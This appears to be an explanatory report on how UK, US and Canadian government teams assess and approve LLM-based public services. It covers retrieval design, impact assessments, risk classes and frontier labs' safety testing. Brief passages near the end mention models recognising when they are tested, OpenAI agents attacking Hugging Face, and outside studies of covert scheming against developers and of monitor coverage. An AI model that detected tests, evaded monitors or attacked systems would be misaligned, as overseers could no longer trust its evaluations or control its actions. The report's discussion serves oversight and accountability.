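# How government teams that build their own LLM tools decide the tools are safe to release

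## Who builds these tools and what a release decision covers

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on text, that writes answers to prompts. A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable models and sell access to them. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some governments have hired their own engineers to build services on these models. One service answers the public's questions about benefits and taxes, another sorts replies to public consultations, and a third summarises asylum interviews. Before a service like this reaches its users, someone in government has to decide that it is ready. The lab's own safety tests are not enough for this decision, because they cover only the model, which is one part of the service.

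### From a question to an answer

An application, or tool, is the model together with its instructions, data sources, filters, screens and rules for use. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers from the guidance on the UK government's website, is a useful example because *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes its parts. The model comes from Anthropic. GDS, which runs the website, chose or built nearly everything around it.

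Suppose a self-employed mother types, "Can I get help with my childminder's fees?" Her question must pass two checks before the tool looks anything up. One is a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks unsuitable questions. The other is a router, in which the model sorts the message by type (such as a greeting, a request for personal advice, or a question that published guidance can answer) to determine how the tool responds. Published guidance can answer her question, so the tool goes on to search it.

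GDS has prepared the website's guidance for that search in advance. Its engineers leave out content that contains personal data, split each page into sections and keep the headings attached. An embedding model, in this case Amazon's Titan, turns each section into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool also turns the mother's question into a vector and looks for the sections whose vectors are closest to it. Engineers commonly measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, q·d / (|q||d|), which equals 1 when both point the same way. This kind of search can find a page headed "Tax-Free Childcare" for someone who has never heard the scheme's name. The tool then reorders the results with weights that GDS worked out after reviewing every type of document on the site, which should move current, relevant guidance to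 the top.

The model writes an answer only at this point. It receives the question, the chosen sections with their headings and page descriptions, and standing instructions to use only this guidance, follow GOV.UK style and cite the pages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the tool gives a partial answer and points to the most closely related page. A second guardrail checks the draft, and the mother sees it if it passes.

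Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool first finds relevant documents and then tells the model to answer only from them. The alternative was fine-tuning, or training the model further on the website's text. *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Government Digital Service (GDS), explains that GDS preferred RAG because the site has more than 700,000 pages and they change often. A model fine-tuned in March could still give the old rates after the new tax year starts in April. With RAG, an editor corrects the page, and the tool can use the new text once the search index is updated.

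RAG narrows the material the model works from, but it does not guarantee a right answer. The search may return the page for employees when the mother is self-employed. The model may have the right page but leave out an exception, or the page itself may be out of date. A guardrail may block a harmless question. Anthropic could test its model thoroughly and still not discover that GDS had weighted its search badly. The application also changes over time. The first prototype, from July 2023, ran on different software from the present version, and GDS checks each change against fixed measures because improving one part can make another worse.

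### The builders

GDS works alongside a smaller British unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI). The previous Conservative government set up i.AI in November 2023, according to the technology site Fudzilla. To attract staff, i.AI paid an average of £67,300 in 2024–25, almost double the civil service median but far below what the labs offer. It merged into GDS in January 2025, and both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By mid-2026 i.AI had about 60 people, most of them from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page.

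In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. Under the plan in the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS goes to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while the Cabinet Office takes over AI adoption across the civil service and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. The fact sheet does not mention i.AI, which presumably moved with GDS. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks the split is a mistake. She points out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the minister for AI now works across two departments and that GDS sits in neither. The AI Security Institute had helped GDS with red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its builders find the faults before release. The two now answer to different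 departments, which may make the testing more independent or may just make it harder to arrange.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) provides services that help other agencies build their own LLM tools. PlatformAI gives them access to commercial models that GovTech has already approved, with a set of guardrails called Sentinel built in. A separate service, Litmus, tests the resulting applications. Si Ying Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* also describes a revised government technology policy under which the required controls depend on how risky a system is.

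The US General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared technology and services to federal agencies, does something similar with USAi. It launched the platform in August 2025 as a six-month trial, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. Federal employees can chat with a model, developers can connect models to their own software, and managers can see how their staff use the service. A shared platform splits the release decision in two. GovTech or GSA decides that the platform is fit for agencies to use, and each agency then has to decide whether a particular use is fit for the people it serves. Checks can be missed if each assumes that the other has done them.

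The National Design Studio is newer and closer to the president. Donald Trump created it by executive order in August 2025 and put Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, in charge as US Chief Design Officer. The studio, GSA and the White House budget office are responsible for America.gov, a chatbot that opened to the public in September 2026. The site runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to Gebbia's remarks in FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026).

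The Obama administration founded an older American team, the US Digital Service, in 2014 to bring engineers into government. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting drive that Musk led. He also placed a temporary DOGE organisation inside it. The temporary organisation ended on 4 July 2026, but the renamed service did not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, noted that Trump's order never called for the wider service to close. In April, an official of the service had said that it was hiring and that it worked on technology strategy within agencies, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. The service's future is less clear, because the White House asked Congress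 for $35 million for it, but a Republican congressman, Dave Joyce, read the same budget request as more or less eliminating DOGE, as E&E News reported in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*. Some DOGE members have stayed on in government. Trump named one of them, Edward Coristine, as the lead engineer of America.gov.

### The tools and the people they can harm

Five cases illustrate the release decision. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, is responsible for one of them, a pair of tools for caseworkers who decide asylum claims.

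| Tool | Who is responsible | What it does | Who is exposed if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | GDS | Answers questions from GOV.UK guidance | A member of the public who acts on a wrong answer and misses, say, a benefit or a deadline |
| Consult | i.AI | Finds themes in consultation replies and assigns each reply to them | People whose views end up under the wrong theme, and the officials who rely on the result |
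| Asylum tools | Home Office | Summarise interview transcripts; search information about applicants' home countries | The asylum applicant |
| USAi | GSA | Gives federal staff access to several commercial models | Federal staff, and the people whose cases they handle |
| America.gov | National Design Studio, GSA and the White House budget office | Directs people to federal services | Anyone who follows a wrong direction |

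The tools are at different stages of release. GDS has begun to open GOV.UK Chat to everyone who has the GOV.UK app, though its *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025) still describes the chatbot as experimental. Consult had a waiting list in 2026, and a rollout across government was planned for 2027, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)*.

The number of people who use a tool is a poor measure of how much harm its mistakes can do. America.gov is open to the American public, and most of its mistakes will probably waste someone's afternoon. The asylum tools serve a limited group of caseworkers, but a summary that leaves out a threat or an arrest could contribute to sending a person back to danger. The applicant does not operate the tool and may be unable to tell when it makes a mistake. Similarly, the analyst using Consult sees its output,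 but the citizen who wrote the reply usually does not. User satisfaction is easy to measure, but it therefore leaves out some of the people whom mistakes could harm most.

### Eight claims

The claim that a tool is safe to release is too vague to test, but it can be split into eight narrower claims that are testable. A team should be able to defend each one with separate evidence.

1. The risk is acceptable. The team has written an impact assessment, a judgement made before use of who could suffer harm and what will limit it, and an official with the authority to do so has accepted the risk that remains.
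2. The model is sound. Either the lab's tests cover what matters for this service, or the government team has tested those points again.
3. The answers are accurate enough for the purpose, by a standard that the team can state.
4. The tool does as well as a person. For Consult the comparison is with an analyst who reads the replies. For GOV.UK Chat it is harder to choose: a helpline adviser, perhaps, or the same user with an ordinary search box.
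5. The tool withstands attack, including the jailbreak, in which a user tries to trick the model into an answer that its makers meant to prevent.
6. A human will catch the errors. This claim is open to the Home Office, whose caseworkers can check a summary against the transcript. It is hardly open to America.gov, where the only person who sees an answer before it has effect is the one who asked.
7. The public can check the tool, because the government has published what it does, how it works and what could go wrong.
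8. The release can be reversed. The team would notice a serious fault in time, and could then restrict the tool or withdraw it.

Teams do not necessarily divide the work this way. GDS groups its evaluation of GOV.UK Chat into automated tests, expert review and live monitoring, each of which supplies evidence for more than one claim. Separating the claims keeps a team from accepting strong evidence for one in place of evidence for another. For example, a high accuracy score on ordinary questions does not show how well a tool handles hostile ones. Some claims still depend on each other. A team can tolerate less accurate summaries if caseworkers reliably correct them, but if caseworkers turn out to skim, the summaries have to be better than the team had planned.

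### Why labs ask a different question

A lab that releases a general-purpose model does not know who will use it or what for. The same model could answer a question about childcare, write software for a hospital or help someone plan an attack. Labs therefore devote much of their pre-release testing to what any user could do with the model. For example, they test whether it could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to defeat them. They publish results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

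A government team knows far more than the lab about the setting in which its tool will be used. GDS knows which guidance its chatbot draws on and can have it decline whole categories of question. The team needs to find out how this one service will affect the people who use it or whose cases pass through it. Most of the harms are smaller than those the labs worry about, but a busy public service can cause many of them. A chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong will give ten thousand wrong answers to a million questions, each with the authority of the state. Testing whether a model will help someone with weapons would detect none of these errors. But because the team rents the model, it has few ways to check independently how the lab trained it.

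The two questions overlap most in a chatbot that anyone can use. GOV.UK Chat is allowed to answer only from official guidance, but the underlying model keeps its general abilities, and a user who jailbreaks it could reach them. GDS has to rely on both Anthropic's safeguards and its own guardrails, and its evidence has to cover how the two work together.

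## Impact assessments and who signs them off

The question of whether a tool's risk is acceptable comes first because the answer determines how much checking the tool gets. Governments classify the risk of each use, whereas labs add safeguards when a model's capabilities pass a threshold. The same rented model may therefore need very little paperwork when it drafts emails for civil servants but a lot when it summarises an asylum interview.

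Britain has no official risk classes for these tools, so a department works through two legal duties and a book of guidance. The US divides tools into high-impact AI and everything else. Canada calculates a risk score for each tool. In all three countries, the body that wants to use the tool makes the first judgement and often the final one too.

### Two duties and a playbook in the UK

Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Three kinds of processing always require an assessment: automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or religion, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The data protection regulator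 has added others, including some uses of new technology.

The team describes what data the tool will take in, explains why it needs that data, sets out the risks to people and lists what it will do about each one. One risk with a public chatbot is that a user types in her medical history without being asked. Filtering out personal details would reduce that risk, as would deleting conversations quickly. The department's data protection officer must advise on the assessment. The law forbids managers from telling the officer how to do the job, but the department can still go ahead over the officer's objection. If the department cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before processing the data. The regulator then has eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and can forbid the processing.

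The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, also legally requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The courts expect officials to do this before they decide, and do not let them delegate the duty to a supplier. The Act does not prescribe a form for this, so departments usually write an equality impact assessment as evidence. For an LLM tool, the team might ask whether it works as well for people who write in their second language, or who describe a disability in unusual words. A department that finds an unequal effect may still go ahead if the effect is not unlawful discrimination.

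One exception to the equality duty affects the Home Office's asylum tools. When officials carry out immigration functions, they do not have to consider the need to advance equality of opportunity in relation to age, religion, nationality or ethnic origin, but they must still consider the need to eliminate discrimination.

GDS published the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* in February 2025 as guidance for teams that buy or build AI. Its ten principles include knowing the technology's limits, keeping meaningful human control and having the right assurance in place. GDS also warns teams against leaving significant decisions to generative AI alone. But the playbook contains no risk classes or penalties, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Its legal force is probably limited to the possibility that a court might ask why a department had departed from the government's own advice.

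Neither legal duty requires a specific official to sign. The organisation is responsible, and each department decides who approves the documents. This makes it harder to establish afterwards who accepted the risk.

### High-impact AI in the US

American agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) (Vought, 2025). The memorandum classifies AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on a person's civil rights or privacy; on access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services; on health and safety; or on critical infrastructure and sensitive government assets.

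Vought lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. The list includes hiring, pay, benefits decisions, fraud detection and risk assessments of asylum seekers. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. The agency must publish a summary of each such determination, and OMB can ask for the full version.

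A high-impact tool needs seven minimum practices:

1. The agency tests the tool before use, in a way that reflects real conditions. If it cannot see inside a rented model, it can send the model questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.
2. It completes a written impact assessment.
3. It monitors the tool after launch for worsening performance, security faults and harm to people's rights.
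4. It trains the staff who operate the tool to interpret the output.
5. It keeps suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. It gives users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate, and takes account of what they write.

The assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, describe the data and the model's fitness for the job, and set out possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also covers costs and a timetable for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the tool then reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments before signing. The American rule is clearer about sign-off than the British ones because one identifiable person signs. But Vought sets no pass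 mark for the tests, so an agency could record a poor result, accept the risk and still complete the paperwork.

An agency can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer has certified it, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency applies the practices as far as practicable. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool on the grounds that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid.

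Most of the argument is about which uses the rules cover, and specifically about what "a principal basis" means. Vought allows a use to be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, but he also accepts that AI can form part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the result. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interpreted the phrase for recruitment. OPM considers that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI-assisted work. By that reasoning, the minimum practices usually don't apply to AI that summarises job applicants and makes recommendations about them, as reported in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

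OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that agencies had been too cautious and were treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets the job. Anex-Ries has the stronger argument. OPM's reading depends on officials doing an independent review, and an agency can only learn whether they do by watching them work with the tool. Yet an agency that assumes the review is independent, and so decides that the tool is not high-impact, may skip practices that include the testing and monitoring needed to check that assumption.

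### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, after which they were supposed to stop using any high-impact tool that did not. FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses already in operation, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, but its published inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

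Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Department of Energy moved two of Microsoft's Copilot products from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The timing looks suspicious so close to a deadline, but the changes may have been fair corrections. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant, and few of its uses would meet Vought's definition of high-impact. Without the reasoning behind each change, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

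Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Perhaps agencies seldom ask for waivers because reclassifying a tool has the same effect and does not need renewing every year.

### How GSA approves a tool

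Two internal bodies at GSA make these decisions, and both have changed their names twice. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024) calls them the AI Governance Board, made up of senior executives, and the AI Safety Team, with staff from the same offices. The Chief AI Officer chaired the Safety Team and assigned each proposal to one of its members, called a steward, who had to summarise it in their own words and present it to the rest. The team could approve or reject ordinary uses. For uses that affected people's rights or safety, the team made a recommendation and the board decided.

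The later *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes an Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board and an AI Oversight Committee in their place. The board sets how much risk GSA will tolerate and approves high-impact uses. The committee reviews every request, but it must now also find new opportunities to use AI.

The current names are the SI Governance Board and the SI Oversight Committee, according to GSA's *SI governance* page, last updated in October 2026. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order covers agencies' websites, reports, letters and policy documents, and that it uses an existing statutory definition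 of AI to define the new term. The lawyer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay the same for now. M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a different statute, but an LLM fits both definitions. GSA's Chief SI Officer is therefore the Chief AI Officer under a new title, and the order did not change how risky any tool is.

Under Whitman's plan, a team with a high-impact tool submits an impact statement and a test plan. The test plan must include real-world trials and show how people could contest the results. The Chief AI Officer, or someone the officer picks, then evaluates the tool. The team must re-register the tool every year it is in use. If a tool breaks the rules after launch, the board can order it terminated, and an incident team shuts it down and reviews what went wrong. GSA had issued no waivers when Whitman wrote the plan.

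Every GSA tool in regular use, whether or not it is high-impact, also needs an Authorization to Operate, which is a senior official's formal decision that the tool's security risk is acceptable. Reviewers check, for example, who can log in, how the system encrypts data and whether it keeps records of use. For cloud products, a government programme called FedRAMP does much of the security review once, so that many agencies can rely on the result. At GSA, adding AI to an existing tool requires a new authorisation. Vought is right to keep this process separate from the acceptance of AI risk, because a system can protect its data and still give a veteran the wrong deadline.

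GSA also sorts its tools into three tiers, based mostly on how deeply it has built each tool into its other systems rather than on risk. Tier 1, which Whitman calls low-risk, includes the staff chatbot and some public-facing pilots that answer questions about federal programmes. A wrong answer from one of those pilots could do more harm than a mistake in a Tier 3 tool that sorts help-desk tickets. When FedScoop checked GSA's public inventory, it did not list uses by risk level, so outsiders could not see how GSA had classed any of them.

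### Canada's score

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government administration, requires it through the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is binding policy for most federal departments but not a statute. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people and systems that only help officials make them. This is wider than the American test, because a Canadian department cannot avoid the assessment by arguing that its tool had only a minor influence on the decision.

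The answers give two totals. The raw impact score, R, adds up points for risk: how serious the decision is, how long its effects last, how vulnerable the people are, what data the system uses and so on. The mitigation score, M, adds up points for precautions such as consultation, bias testing and a way to appeal. The final score, as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, is:

- 100 × R / R_max, if M is below 80% of its maximum
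- 100 × 0.85 × R / R_max, if M is 80% of its maximum or more

A score up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. At Level II and above, a qualified expert has to review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary before launch. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department's most senior official has to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board has to approve a Level IV system.

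Suppose a department wants a tool to recommend which benefit claims need a closer look. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume maximums of 200 points for risk and 50 for mitigation (the real totals change as the Treasury Board revises the questions). The tool gets 110 risk points, or 55%, which is Level III. The team has earned 42 mitigation points, or 84%, so it may take 15% off the risk score. That leaves 93.5 points, or 46.75%, and the tool drops to Level II. It no longer needs the senior official's approval, and the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. With 39 mitigation points, or 78%, it would have stayed at Level III.

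So one or two answers about precautions can decide who has to approve a tool. The 15% reduction can lower the level of any system whose raw score is just above a boundary. For example, a Level III system drops to Level II if its raw score is no more than about 59%. A very dangerous system stays at Level IV, since a raw score of 90% is still 76.5% after the reduction.

The score makes it possible to compare tools and see which answers mattered, and departments must publish the results. But the score is less objective than it looks, partly because the Treasury Board chose the weights and cut-offs. Adding points together also lets low scores on many questions dilute a severe harm on one. Many of the mitigation questions ask whether a process exists, which is much easier to show than whether it works. The department that owns the system also fills in the form, so Canada's immigration department,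 for example, placed its own system for sorting visitor visa applications at Level II.

### Three tools under the three sets of rules

The classes below follow from the wording of the rules, because no government has assessed the same three tools under all of them. An agency with the full details could reasonably classify the tools differently.

| Tool | UK | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chatbot | Data protection assessment likely if staff enter personal data; equality duty applies | Not high-impact for drafting and summarising | Outside the directive unless it helps decide someone's case |
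| Consultation analyser | Data protection assessment likely; equality duty applies to the tool and to the policy under consultation | Probably not high-impact | Probably outside the directive |
| Asylum summariser | Data protection assessment required; equality duty applies, with the immigration exception | Presumed high-impact if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | Inside the directive, probably at Level II or III |

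The staff chatbot is the hardest to classify because it has no single use. GSA can approve USAi for drafting, but an official at another agency may later paste in a benefit claim and ask whether to reject it. If the official relies on the reply, that use is high-impact under Vought's definition, even though the software is the same. The agency would need to forbid such uses, check its records for them or assess them separately.

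All of these schemes are mostly about decisions on individuals, which leaves a gap for tools like Consult, which finds themes in replies to public consultations. If Consult put a thousand replies from disabled people under the wrong theme, no single person would lose a benefit or a visa, but ministers could choose a worse policy. The American definition barely covers this kind of harm. British law covers it slightly better, because the courts require officials to consider consultation replies conscientiously, so a badly sorted consultation could put the policy at legal risk.

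British law almost certainly requires an assessment for the asylum summariser, because interview transcripts contain people's religion, politics, sexuality and experiences of violence. In the US, Vought's list includes asylum, but an agency could borrow OPM's argument that the summary is not a principal basis for any decision, because the caseworker reads the transcript and reaches an independent view. But a summary is meant to save the caseworker from reading everything, so the argument gets weaker as the tool saves more time. The legal dispute over the Home Office's own tools involves the same issue.

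### The builder as judge

There are decent reasons to let the team that builds a tool classify it. The team knows the tool best, and an outside body would need a large technical staff to keep up, since Veterans Affairs alone had 90 high-impact uses in operation. Vought wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results, which gives them a reason to be careful.

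But that official also wants the programme to succeed, and a high-impact class brings delay and cost. The Chief AI Officer's position is even more awkward, because Vought makes the same person responsible for promoting AI, tracking high-impact uses and deciding on waivers. At GSA, this officer also does the independent evaluation or picks who does, and helps to lead the board that approves the tool. The required reviewer must not have worked on the tool, which helps, but still belongs to the agency that wants it. Labs have a similar conflict of interest when they judge their own models, with more money at stake, but someone wrongly refused a benefit or asylum cannot switch to another government.

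Agencies sort their tools in different ways. FedScoop found that most adopted OMB's definition in their 2025 compliance plans, but that some took much more elaborate steps than others to apply it.

Very few outsiders can stop a tool before launch. A British department has to tell the regulator about a tool in advance only if the department concludes that a high risk remains. Canada's Treasury Board has to approve a tool only if the department's own assessment answers add up to Level IV. In both countries, a team that underestimates the risk also avoids the outsider who might have corrected the estimate.

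Outside checks are stronger after launch, at least in Britain. In March 2024 the data protection regulator found that the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a pilot that fitted GPS tags to up to 600 migrants. The regulator issued an enforcement notice and a warning, though the pilot had ended the previous December.

The courts can go further. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a Cardiff man challenged live facial recognition, which the police had been trying out since 2017. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force's data protection assessment was deficient. It also ruled that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, which the judges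 found understandable, but they held that this did not release the police from their own duty. A department that pays to use a lab's LLM is in much the same position and would be unwise to rely on the lab's assurances alone.

The threat of a court ruling can be enough to make a department withdraw a tool. In August 2020 the Home Office dropped an algorithm that sorted visa applications, partly by nationality, after campaigners sued. Such cases depend on someone learning that the tool exists and finding the money to sue.

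American claimants are in a weaker position because Vought states that his memorandum creates no rights for the public. A person harmed by a tool could still sue under privacy, civil rights or administrative law, but a missing impact assessment would not by itself give them a case. OMB can call for an agency's records and review its compliance, and auditors do much of the remaining scrutiny.

Auditors can challenge an agency's classification of its tools, as happened at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms. The SBA had reported no high-impact uses to OMB. Its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, then found a pilot that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent and was missing from the SBA's inventory. Managers insisted that the pilot was not high-impact, and the inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up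 its AI game* (2026). The managers' position is hard to defend because fraud detection is on Vought's list. They might have had a better case under the exemption for pilots, but that requires a certificate from the Chief AI Officer and would not make the use low-impact.

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. An inspector general can publish findings and press an agency to act, but cannot reclassify a tool or switch it off. The president can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the SBA's. Congress can do more because it writes the laws and controls agencies' funding. So far, the House Small Business Committee has advanced a bill that would require the SBA to report on its use of AI every year.

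## What the model's maker has tested and what the government team tests again

A department would be unwise to rely on a lab's assurances alone, so it has to work out which of the lab's tests apply to its own tool and which risks the lab had no reason to look for.

### How a lab decides to release a model

The big labs each publish a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the lab will do if a model has them. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 by the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI), describes a threshold as a testable ability that signals a potentially severe risk and should trigger particular actions. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework,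 for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI must then have strong enough safeguards in place before it releases the model.

Testing usually starts with the quickest methods. For example, an automated set of questions can show within days whether a new model knows much more about viruses than the last one. If it does, evaluators run more demanding tests. They may give the model software tools and tell it to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Specialists may also try to get dangerous help from it in conversation. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. If 30% of the people with the model complete a task and 20% of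 the others do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. UK AISI expected the quickest tests to take a week or two, including checks and reporting, and the most in-depth to take several weeks.

Evaluators want to know the most a skilled attacker could get from the model, so they refine their prompts, add software and try to get round its refusals. The lab separately tests its safeguards, which can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) and limiting who may use the model. If the lab cannot make the safeguards strong enough for the model's abilities, it can restrict the release or hold the model back.

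Anthropic made different choices for two similar models in 2026. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The evidence supports Anthropic's caution, though not every claim people made about the model.

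In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The difference was the safeguards, which send some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it has no plans to release. This does not prove that Anthropic thought Model 2 too dangerous to sell, since a lab may have commercial reasons for keeping a model to itself.

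Thresholds can look more exact than they are, and evaluators who agree about a model's risk can still disagree about whether it has crossed one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, checked Anthropic's account of the risk that AI could take over much of the lab's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside evaluators matter here because Anthropic both wrote the threshold and made the official judgement.

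### Outsiders inside the labs

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, gives three reasons why testing only the finished version of a model is too late. A model can do harm while the lab is using it internally, long before its public release. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. And models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety.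 Apollo points to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished version could not have caught it.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the lab cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees got company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

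The exceptions to METR's access include customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the design of the models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes these terms. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may tell readers whether it thought a redaction was justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access see only what the company chooses to show them and need its permission to publish.

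METR's recent reports show how much these terms matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's next project, which went much deeper, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers.

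That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, and deeper access will tend to reveal more secrets. But the secrecy leaves readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still better, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although labs give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

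OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each a separate task.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), then probably test its monitors | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
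| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publishing about internal-only models |
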